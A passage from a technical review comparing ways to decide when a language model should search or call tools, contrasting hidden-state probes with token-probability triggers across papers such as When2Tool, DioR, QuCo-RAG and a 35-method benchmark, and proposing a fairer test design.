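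During generation, the system takes the dot product of each token's hidden state with this direction, averages it over the layers and scales it using the scores of earlier tokens. With the threshold at 0, a negative score marks the token as unconfident. The system ignores stopwords and words that have already appeared. If any other token in the current segment is unconfident, the system retrieves documents and the model rewrites the segment with them. The query is either the user's question plus the segment without its unconfident new words, or a new query written by the model.

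A second direction, for honesty, comes from the same procedure with "honest" and "dishonest" instructions. The system adds 0.3 times this direction to every token's hidden state at every layer, to discourage the model from making up plausible details.

Liu and colleagues report that CtrlA outperformed earlier dynamic retrieval methods on a varied set of tasks. These included writing biographies, so CtrlA is one of the few internal-state methods tested on long text. But the steering also changes the answers, so the overall result doesn't show how good the trigger is. The confidence direction may also partly reflect tone, since it comes from a model playing a role, and a model can state a false birth date as confidently as a true one.

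### Deciding before the answer begins

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied the broader decision of whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator, a code runner or a search engine. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. Some tasks depend on the size of a calculation, some on knowledge and some on following many steps without error. An easy knowledge task is to name the capital of France, and a hard one is to answer a question about an invented entity that appears only in the tool's documents.

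The method has four steps:

1. The researchers make the model answer each training task without tools. If it fails, they label the task as needing a tool.
2. They join the hidden states of the prompt's last token from all layers and train a linear probe on them, using 900 tasks.
3. For a new task, the system compares the probe score with a threshold. Below the threshold, it starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Above it, the reply starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."
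4. The model continues from that sentence, and may still do the opposite.

The probe's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96 on six models, and reading it took less than a millisecond. The table compares ordinary prompting with the probe at a threshold of 0.5, on 2,250 test tasks that don't require a chain of calls.

| Model | Accuracy | Tool calls | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 | −21% |
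| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 | −34% |

On average, the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked very badly on the Llama models. Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 31.2% because the model wrote out a plan to call a tool but never made a valid call.

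The two Llama models differed in ways the average doesn't show. What the opening sentence said had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% and its calls between about 2,800 and 3,000 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so its improvement must come mostly from having an opening sentence at all, and very little from the probe's decisions. Llama-3.1-8B did better when the system forced the format of the reply instead of suggesting it. At a threshold of 0.3, forcing the format reduced its calls by 20% and its accuracy by 1.6 points.

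The probe can also increase tool use. On tasks that chain three calls, the Llama models used tools too rarely. With the probe, Llama-3.1-8B made 35% more calls and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%.

Sun and colleagues also tried other signals with the same opening sentences on Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe reached 90.4% accuracy. Asking the model whether it could manage without a tool reached 87.1%, and using the probability of a tool call as the first token reached 85.6%. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from surface features of the tasks, such as very long numbers. A probe trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones was somewhat less accurate than the original probe (82.2% against 84.8%) when the two made a similar number of calls, but the researchers don't rule out that such features help.

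The results for web search are less clear. On 250 HotpotQA questions, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searches fell by 56% and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Both accuracy gains are within the margin of error, and the researchers report results at the best threshold for each dataset. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory saved about as many searches as the probe. With that prompt, the model made 367 searches on HotpotQA (404 with the probe) and 312 on 2WikiMultihopQA (297 with the probe). Its accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 26.0%. On Natural Questions, where the model already searched only about once per question, the probe saved 6% of searches and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

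*Retrieval as Generation* (2026) found a related pattern in a model trained to write one marker before searching and another before answering. The model's hidden states at the end of the prompt form separate clusters for the two choices. The model's choice can therefore be predicted from these states, but it may still be wrong.

### Errors that a search can't fix

Baek's and Sun's probes both learn to predict whether an answer is wrong, but a system that pays for each search needs a prediction of whether searching will correct the answer. The invented figures below illustrate the difference for 100 questions.

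| | Right after searching | Wrong after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Right without searching | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong without searching | 20 | 30 |

The model answers 50 questions correctly if it never searches and 60 if it always searches. With a perfect error probe, it would search on the 50 questions it would otherwise get wrong, and answer 70 correctly. With a perfect predictor of whether searching helps, it would also answer 70 correctly, but with only 20 searches.

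In the cost formula from the section on thresholds, g is the chance that a search repairs an error and h is the chance that it spoils a correct answer. Here g is 20/50, or 0.4, and h is 10/50, or 0.2. But these are averages, and an error probe could give the same score to two questions with very different chances of repair. A question about an obscure person's birth date may have a very high risk of error and almost no chance of repair, because no document gives the date. A question about yesterday's election may have an equally high risk, but a search would almost certainly settle it.

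This matters little in When2Tool, because the models usually succeed once they use the right tool. It matters more on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require several facts. Qwen3-4B answered only about 20% of them correctly even with search, and a probe trained on the dataset had an AUC of just 0.64.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, trained a classifier on all four outcomes in the table. Their models answer questions about images, and the search looks for similar images on the web, which can mislead the model. In one example, a search for a plant in the mint family returned a lookalike, horehound, and the model then gave the wrong family.

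The classifier reads a text hidden state and an average of the image's hidden states, first for the original image alone and then with a screenshot of the search results. The system can apply its prediction in two ways:

- The cautious rule uses the results only if the classifier predicts that they will turn a wrong answer into a right one.
- The liberal rule uses the results unless the classifier predicts that they will turn a right answer into a wrong one.

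The rules differ only when the classifier predicts the same outcome with or without retrieval. If its predictions were perfect, the rules would be equally accurate, so any difference in accuracy comes from its mistakes. The cautious rule did better on OK-VQA, whose questions require common sense and general knowledge, while the liberal rule did better on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, whose questions are about particular species, landmarks and objects.

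With Idefics2, accuracy on InfoSeek was 14.2% without the search results, 17.2% when they were always used and 20.3% with the classifier. On OK-VQA, always using the results lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 56.7%, while the classifier raised it to 60.1%. With Qwen2-VL, the classifier gained at most 0.6 points over always using the results. The system still has to search for every question, because the classifier can't run without the screenshot.

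The same limit applies to Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*. They predict the size of the benefit, which they define as

gain = log(answer quality with documents / answer quality without them)

If quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or 0.69. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gives the same gain, although both answers are useless in that case. More than 30% of HotpotQA questions had a negative gain.

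The method runs the model once on the question alone and once on the question with five retrieved passages. Before the model writes anything, a probe estimates the quality of each answer from the final hidden states. Two sets of LoRA adapters, one for each input, help the probe make these estimates. On two models with 8 and 10 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual gain from retrieval was between 0.35 and 0.61. A text classifier that also read both answers reached 0.45 to 0.89, but the model had to write both answers first.

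Predictions made before the search, from statistics about the question's words, barely correlated with the gain. Dado and colleagues did not test a probe on the question alone, so hidden states might still predict the gain earlier. In *Fast or Better?*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) used labels that would suit such a probe. They tried each question with no search, one search and several searches, and labelled it with the option that gave a right answer with the fewest searches. They left out questions that no option answered correctly. They used these labels to train a text classifier, which also works with models whose hidden states are not available.

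A system that searches repeatedly also needs a way to determine when to stop. *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that existing internal-state methods are not designed to measure what each extra round of retrieval adds.

### The gap in long text

The table puts the methods in order of when they act, including DioR, which is described below.

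| Method | When it decides | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Once, before the answer | Whether to call a tool |
| Dado and colleagues | Once, after a search | Whether to use the results |
| Du and colleagues | Once, after a search | Whether to use the results |
| Baek and colleagues (Probing-RAG) | After each full draft | Whether to search again |
| Yao and colleagues (SeaKR) | Before each reasoning step | Whether to search |
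| Liu and colleagues (CtrlA) | In mid-text, after each segment | Whether to search and rewrite the segment |
| DioR | Before the answer, then at each token | Whether to search and continue from the flagged token |

As of December 2026, no published system appears to use a token-level hallucination probe to trigger a search in long text. CtrlA is close, but its signal is a confidence direction rather than a probe trained on errors.

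In *DioR*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to judge the question before the model answers and another to flag hallucinated tokens as the model writes. To train the second, they had Llama-2-7B continue Wikipedia articles and labelled a continuation as hallucinated if its names, dates and numbers did not match the original. When this classifier flags a token, the system cuts the text there, retrieves documents, and has the model continue using them.

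DioR scored 27.4% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 21.9% for DRAGIN. When the researchers replaced the token classifier with a rule that searched whenever a token's probability fell below 0.5, the score dropped to 22.3%. But the answers were at most 256 tokens long, and only the final answer was graded. The paper is also unclear about the classifier's inputs. It describes the classifier as based on the model's internal state but lists the original Wikipedia article as an input, which a working system would not have.

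Other work has built the parts separately. Obeso and colleagues use a probe to score tokens in long text, but they only use it to halt short answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also flags tokens in real time and leaves combining this with retrieval to future work. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes a complete loop in which the model writes a draft, goes back to the flagged sentence, retrieves and rewrites. However, the loop is triggered by DRAGIN's uncertainty score rather than a probe, and it retrieves from a long input that the system has hidden from the model, not from outside sources.

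### How a span-level loop could work

Take the false sentence about George Cukor's birth from earlier: "He was born on August 4, 1899." A system that combined these parts could handle it as follows:

1. **Flag the span.** The system holds back the sentence until it is complete. One probe marks the date as a single span and a second scores it, as in Prasad and colleagues' system. Asking the model directly would be a poor substitute, because Obeso and colleagues found that its AUC on long answers was only 0.58 to 0.68.
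2. **Write the query.** As in FLARE, the query leaves out the doubtful detail. Since the sentence only has "He", the system also has to take the name from earlier in the text and search for "George Cukor born".
3. **Check the results.** If no document gives the date, the system skips the rewrite and makes the claim vaguer or deletes it. A predictor of benefit like Dado's could help here.
4. **Roll back.** Returning to the word before the date is enough if only the date is wrong. Returning to the start of the sentence is safer, because the model can then drop a false premise, such as a prize that the person never won.
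5. **Rewrite with the evidence.** The model writes the sentence again with the documents in its input.
6. **Check the new span.** The system compares the new date with the documents before releasing the sentence.

The last check needs a different detector, because the first probe was trained on text written without documents. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) built a detector for text written with retrieved documents. It measures how strongly the documents influence each token, both directly and through the tokens before it, then smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label. It can show that the new date came from a document, but not that the document is right or about the same George Cukor.

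The system could rewrite the sentence in a separate context and return only the finished sentence to the answer. If it instead put the documents before the answer, the model would have to reprocess all the earlier text after each search, and the probe's later scores could shift.

In the earlier example of a 60-claim answer, the probe flags 8.4 of the 12 false claims and 4.8 of the 48 true ones, so the system runs about 13 searches. If these searches correct 60% of the flagged false claims and make 5% of the flagged true ones false, the answer ends up with about 53 true claims and 7 false ones, and its factual precision rises from 80% to 88%. Deleting the flagged claims instead would raise precision to 92% but leave only 43 true claims.

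Thirteen searches would noticeably slow the answer if each one paused generation. To run fewer, the system could use one search for all flagged spans in a sentence, or raise the threshold. It could also delete any claim that fails the final check, which would bring precision closer to that of deletion while keeping the repaired claims. None of this would help with the 3.6 false claims the probe never flags.

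## Whether probes make better retrieval triggers than token probabilities

The span-level loop described above could also run on token probabilities, which every model produces anyway. A probe needs labelled training data and access to hidden states, so it is only worth building if it works better. There is fairly good evidence that probes find more errors in long text than token probabilities do, but very little on whether this leads to better answers for the same number of searches.

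### Which signal finds more errors

Obeso and colleagues compared their linear probe with entropy on the same spans. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the probes had not seen in training. The figures are AUCs.

| Text | Model | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.85 |
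| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The probe detects errors much better than entropy on long answers. On LongFact with the 70B model, it catches 65% of errors at a 10% false positive rate, while entropy catches 30%. Semantic entropy has almost the same AUC as ordinary entropy here, but catches 39% of errors at that false positive rate. On short trivia answers from the 8B model, entropy does slightly better than the probe and needs no setup.

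*Detection Without Correction* found that token probabilities did better than a probe in tests of seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. The probe used the hidden state just before the answer or after one of the answer's first four tokens, whichever position worked best. The paper compared it with the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the whole answer adjusted for length.

| Model | Parameters | Confidence | Linear probe |
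|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.749 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.752 | 0.671 |

Confidence did better than the probe on all five of these models. (For the last two, the paper's introduction gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087, but its results table gives 0.101 and 0.081.) The probe did slightly better on two smaller models, but neither signal was much use there.

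The paper argues that a probe's real advantage is that it can flag a question before the model writes anything. The evidence for this is modest. On the four models above a billion parameters, the AUC before the first token was only 0.60 to 0.66. The signal was significantly stronger before the first token than four tokens later in only two of the seven models, and in only one after correction for multiple tests. The probabilities for the first token are also available before anything is written, since the model computes them before the software picks a token. But measuring the confidence of a complete answer requires a draft, so a probe that worked before the answer could save the computation needed to write one.

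The steering mentioned earlier, which corrected no errors, was part of the same experiment. The researchers added the probe's direction to one layer's hidden state just before the answer, at six strengths. The correction rate stayed at zero even when they sampled answers at random, which is odd because resampling alone usually corrects a few errors. The edits may have damaged the text, so the result is stronger evidence against this edit than against steering in general.

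### Why the two experiments disagree

Text length explains part of the difference. A trivia answer contains little besides the fact itself, so uncertainty about the next word is mostly uncertainty about the fact. In an actor's biography, the next word may also be uncertain because several films could correctly be mentioned next. A probe can learn to distinguish uncertainty about what is true from uncertainty about what to mention, which entropy can't do.

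Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because both experiments include TriviaQA. The training data matters there. Obeso and colleagues trained their probe on about 25,000 labelled answers, whereas each probe in *Detection Without Correction* was trained on about 400. Those smaller-data probes also used at most the first few tokens of an answer, while Obeso's probe and the token-probability measure they were compared with used the whole answer. Probes and token probabilities both did worse in *Detection Without Correction*, perhaps because it marked as wrong any answer that didn't exactly match the expected one.

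The kind of training text matters too. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many examples they had. That gap would lower the probe's 0.85 on LongFact to about 0.75, the same as entropy. Most probes used to trigger searches were trained on short questions, so they may have no advantage over entropy in longer text such as a biography.

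Obeso's comparison favours the probe, however, because the probe was trained on thousands of labels and entropy involved no training. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) show how much training can add to token probabilities. They recorded the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at every step and trained a small recurrent network to judge the whole response from that sequence. Its F1 score was 0.670, compared with 0.430 for the best classifier that used only averages and similar summaries. The network processes the finished response in both directions, which a streaming trigger can't do, but a forward-only version still scored 0.600.

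Shapiro and colleagues did not test their detector against Obeso's probes, so nobody knows how much of the probes' lead on long text would remain against it. Some probably would, since Zhang and Pei's trained network did much better with the model's internal activity than with the output distribution alone, though it predicted future uncertainty rather than errors.

### What the lead could be worth

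The earlier example of a 60-claim answer with 12 false claims gives a rough idea of what better detection could achieve. Suppose each trigger can start about 13 searches and, as before, a search corrects 60% of false claims and spoils 5% of true ones. The table uses the LongFact AUCs for the 70B model and assumes that the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

| Trigger | False claims searched | True claims searched | Factual precision afterwards |
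|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.6 | 10.6 | 82% |
| Entropy | 5.2 | 8.1 | 84% |
| Linear probe | 7.7 | 5.5 | 87% |
| Perfect detector | 12 | 1.2 | 92% |

Without any searches, precision is 80%. The probe has a much higher AUC than entropy, but using it to trigger searches yields only about 3 points more precision, because both triggers run the same number of searches and many searches fail. The saving in searches is more impressive, since entropy would need about 24 searches to reach as many false claims as the probe does with 13.

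This calculation assumes that a search is equally likely to fix an error whichever signal detected it. If probes mostly detect errors about obscure people, for whom no document exists, the gain would be smaller.

### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

The broadest comparison of final answers is in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), which tests 35 methods with Llama-3.1-8B on six question-answering datasets, using 500 questions from each. Eight are complete systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR. The other 27 are uncertainty measures, all used in the same simple procedure. The model answers without documents, then a small classifier uses the uncertainty score to decide whether to search. If so, the model answers again with the search results.

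The table shows the share of responses that contained the expected answer. For Natural Questions, it also shows the resources used per question. "Mean entropy" is the average entropy of the response's tokens.

| Method | Natural Questions | Model calls | Searches | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 63.6% | 31.8% | 28.6% |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 61.0% | 37.4% | 41.0% |
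| Mean entropy | 49.8% | 1.9 | 0.88 | 65.0% | 37.8% | 41.0% |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 3.1 | 2.07 | 64.8% | 42.4% | 37.2% |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.24 | 66.6% | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 65.6% | 39.8% | 42.4% |

On Natural Questions, mean entropy, the simplest trigger, matches or beats the complete systems with a fraction of the model calls. The margin of error is about 4 points, so it is clearly ahead only of FLARE and SeaKR. It does no better than always searching, and skips only 12% of the searches. Counting model calls somewhat overstates how slow SeaKR is, since a computer can draw its 20 samples in parallel. SeaKR's experiments took about 6 hours in total, compared with 18 for DRAGIN and FLARE.

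A retrieval trigger can help most on TriviaQA. Always searching did slightly worse there than never searching, because the model already knew most of the answers and some of the documents led it to wrong ones. Using mean entropy as the trigger scored higher than both while searching on only 30% of questions, but even on this dataset the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

On questions that combine several facts, the complete systems do better, but not necessarily because of their triggers. The simple procedure can search only once, while DRAGIN searched 2.9 times per question on 2WikiMultihopQA, with a new query each time. IRCoT, which searches after every sentence of reasoning and has no uncertainty trigger, scored 45.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 43.8% on HotpotQA, about the same as DRAGIN, but it needed 4.4 searches per question on 2WikiMultihopQA. Repeated searching seems to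 produce the better answers, and the trigger reduces the number of searches needed.

The comparison also favours the uncertainty measures in one respect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted several kinds of classifier to each measure on each dataset and reported the one that gave the best answers, but they left the complete systems at their original settings.

### Why a better detector need not give better answers

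On simple questions, the score SeaKR computes from hidden states best predicted whether the model knew the answer. Its AUC on TriviaQA was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for mean entropy and 0.52 for DRAGIN. But SeaKR's answers were among the worst on Natural Questions and SQuAD.

One cause is the threshold, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept from the original SeaKR paper. On all three sets of simple questions, the system searched exactly once per question. Its trigger evidently fired every time, so the quality of the score didn't affect the decision. Another cause is that the score itself was poor on questions that combine several facts. Its AUC was 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA, worse than guessing, and about 0.55 on the other two datasets, while the AUC of mean entropy was between 0.64 and 0.70.

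Across methods, detection AUC had almost no correlation with the share of correct answers (−0.02). But among the 27 uncertainty measures, which use the same prompt and retriever, the rankings by AUC and by correct answers had a correlation of 0.65. Better detection seems to help when the rest of the system stays the same, but differences in queries, prompts and the number of searches can easily hide the benefit.

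Three of the 27 measures use hidden states, and they performed poorly. However, unlike trained error probes, they measure how far a hidden state lies from those in a reference set, on the theory that unusual states go with errors. With these scores, the classifier triggered retrieval on at least 95% of questions in five datasets and at most 8% in TriviaQA, so it was mostly learning which dataset a question came from.

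Even a well-timed search fails if the query repeats the model's error. Min and colleagues give an example in which the question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The model wrongly named Igor Maslennikov as the director. FLARE's trigger fired, but the system searched for "Igor Maslennikov" and found nothing useful.

Searching also can't fix some errors, as the previous section explained. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point about systems that act over many steps, where a high probability of failure doesn't show whether intervening now would change the outcome.

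### Confident errors and counts from the training data

Min and colleagues go further, arguing that signals from inside a model are unreliable in principle because models are often confident when they are wrong. In the same example, DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to the invented director and triggered retrieval only at the invented name of his mother. Min and colleagues' own system, QuCo-RAG, relies on counts from training data instead. The film's title was rare in the data, so the system searched before answering, and the model named the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then invented a mother for him, but the two names never occurred together in the data, so the system searched again and found the right answer.

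The table shows exact-match scores for two sizes of OLMo-2 on 1,000 questions from each dataset. ETC is the method that detects sudden changes in entropy.

| Method | 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 7B, HotpotQA | 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 32B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 20.1% | 22.6% | 33.3% | 22.0% |
| Search once | 23.7% | 29.7% | 37.4% | 29.5% |
| FLARE | 22.9% | 20.3% | 32.0% | 28.3% |
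| DRAGIN | 22.8% | 17.5% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| ETC | 23.4% | 25.1% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| SeaKR | 25.3% | 24.8% | 30.2% | 28.7% |
| Corpus counts | 32.7% | 35.3% | 46.8% | 41.6% |

Triggers based on corpus counts score highest in every case, by a wide margin. Among the others, hidden states have no consistent advantage over token probabilities. SeaKR, which uses hidden states, beats ETC, which uses token probabilities, by about 2 points in the first column but trails it by almost 6 in the third. Searching once at the start beats most of the triggers, which suggests that some of them were badly tuned for these models.

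The margin reflects more than the trigger, because QuCo-RAG also writes its queries differently. In the film example, its second query was "Xawery Żuławski mother", without the invented name. A test without the check on finished sentences comes closer to isolating the decision to search. In that test, the system searched at most once, before answering, and used the question as its query. It scored 27.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA with 0.76 searches per question, compared with 23.7% for a system that always searched once. Rarity in the training data therefore seems to be a useful reason to search.

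The results by name frequency support part of the objection. On questions about the rarest names, DRAGIN and FLARE scored about the same as the model without retrieval, even though they ran searches, while using corpus counts to trigger retrieval gained 10 to 17 points. The internal signals were competitive for moderately common names but did worse again for common ones. Min's team suggests overconfidence as the reason, which fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that false associations are most common for popular subjects.

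The ranking was similar for long answers. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that take eight to ten sentences to answer, QuCo-RAG scored 28.5 on a measure that combines correctness with similarity to reference answers. Searching once at the start scored 26.5, not searching 22.7, FLARE 22.5 and DRAGIN 19.6. FLARE ran 4.5 searches per question but did no better than not searching, perhaps because the extra documents made the text less coherent.

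Min's team did not test trained probes, so none of this is evidence about them. SeaKR measures agreement between samples and is not trained on labelled errors. A probe trained on false dates could catch some errors that entropy misses, although Cheang's results suggest it would still struggle with the most confident ones. Corpus counts can also miss support for a true claim that uses an unfamiliar alias, and they don't cover events after the collection ends. Running the index locally takes about 28 terabytes of disk but no graphics processors. Corpus counts have the strong advantage of working on closed models. With GPT-5-chat, the method scored 5.5 to 8.7 points above the best alternative.

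### Leaving the decision to the model

In many commercial assistants, the model itself triggers retrieval by calling a search tool, without a probe or a threshold. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this behavior in five commercial models, each with its vendor's own web search. Half of the 400 multiple-choice questions concerned widely known facts, and the other half came from news articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training data ended.

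The search rates for three of the models were:

| Model | Known facts | Recent news | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as the word "recent" or the year 2025, but only one question about known facts did, so part of the models' apparent self-knowledge is a response to wording. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still ran a search for about four-fifths of the news questions that had no cue.

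Mistral Small rarely searched, though 38 of its 39 searches led to correct answers. It skipped the search on 152 news questions and then chose "not enough information" on 90 of them. Searching whenever the model abstained would have raised its search rate on news from 20% to 68%, without a probe or a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that a model's internal activity can hold information that the model doesn't use in its decisions.

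The search behaviour of the other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not interpretable. The test's software marked every Gemini response as a search, and many of Claude's apparent searches ended in abstentions that the software may have caused. The comparison between the remaining models is also confounded, because most of them saw an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts but GPT-5 mini did not.

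These questions are also much easier to sort than the claims in a biography, because the models answered at least 98% of the known-fact questions correctly without searching and could hardly have memorised the news. A retrieval trigger matters most for facts that the model may or may not have learned, such as the birth date of a minor film director, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan included almost none of those.

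Training can improve a model's judgement of its own uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained models either to state a calibrated confidence or to write a marker when uncertain, and used these signals to trigger a single search. On 500 questions from each of five datasets, both versions gave better answers than FLARE and DRAGIN with far fewer searches. Stated confidence worked better than the marker. Asking a model without this training for the same signals worked poorly, so here too, probes should be compared with models trained to express uncertainty.

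A model that can search at will may still search badly. In tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 54.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA without any retrieval and 42.9% with its own web search. On HotpotQA, it fell from 40.1% to 8.9%. The researchers blame noisy search results. Exact-match scoring also gives no credit to a right answer in an unexpected format, which may explain part of the fall.

### What a fair test would involve

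A fair test would change only the trigger. The model, the way it writes queries, the retriever, the documents and the number of searches would all stay the same. For long text, researchers could do most of this with a fixed set of drafts:

1. One model writes 500 long answers without searching.
2. One tool marks the spans to be judged, and graders label each as true or false.
3. The system searches for every span, including the true ones, using the same method to write each query. It then rewrites the span with the results, and graders label the new version.
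4. Each trigger scores the original spans. The researchers set its threshold on separate answers so that every trigger runs the same average number of searches, for example 3, 6 or 12 per answer.
5. For each trigger and each budget, they calculate factual precision and the number of correct claims.

Step 3 records in advance how a search would affect each span, so comparing another trigger doesn't require generating new text. With 60 claims per answer, this step takes 30,000 searches. It would also show directly whether the errors probes find are easier or harder for a search to repair than those token probabilities find.

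A comparison of triggers should include entropy, the lowest token probability in the span, a detector trained on token probabilities, a linear probe, the model's stated confidence and random choice. The detector and the probe should be trained on the same labels. A trigger that uses the true labels would show how much room for improvement remains.

Tests on fixed drafts don't measure how a correction affects later text, and that effect produced most of the improvement in Prasad and colleagues' experiments. The best two or three triggers would therefore need a second test during live generation that counts model calls and waiting time as well as searches. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) is a good example of how to do this accounting. It compares ways of controlling retrieval under shared limits and counts the tokens each one uses to rewrite queries, check and answer. None of its standard baselines reads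 hidden states.

Most experiments in this field also use 500 to 1,000 questions, which may be too few to detect a small difference between triggers. If two triggers lead to different results on 10% of short questions and one is truly 2 points better, researchers would need about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to meet all of these conditions. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) comes close to meeting the one on search budget. Its trigger uses the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely tokens. At matched budgets, this trigger did as well as or better than systems that have the model critique its own output, while searching on roughly 5% to 25% of questions. The methods it was compared with included FLARE and a nearest-neighbour classifier, but apparently no probe of the generating model's hidden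 states.

Two experiments described earlier compare a learned classifier with a probability rule inside the same system, and the classifier did better in both. But DioR tested only one probability threshold and did not match the number of searches between the two. Sun and colleagues did match the number of tool calls. Their result is the best evidence so far in favour of probes, but it concerns one small model deciding once per task, and many of the tasks called for a calculator or a code runner rather than a search.
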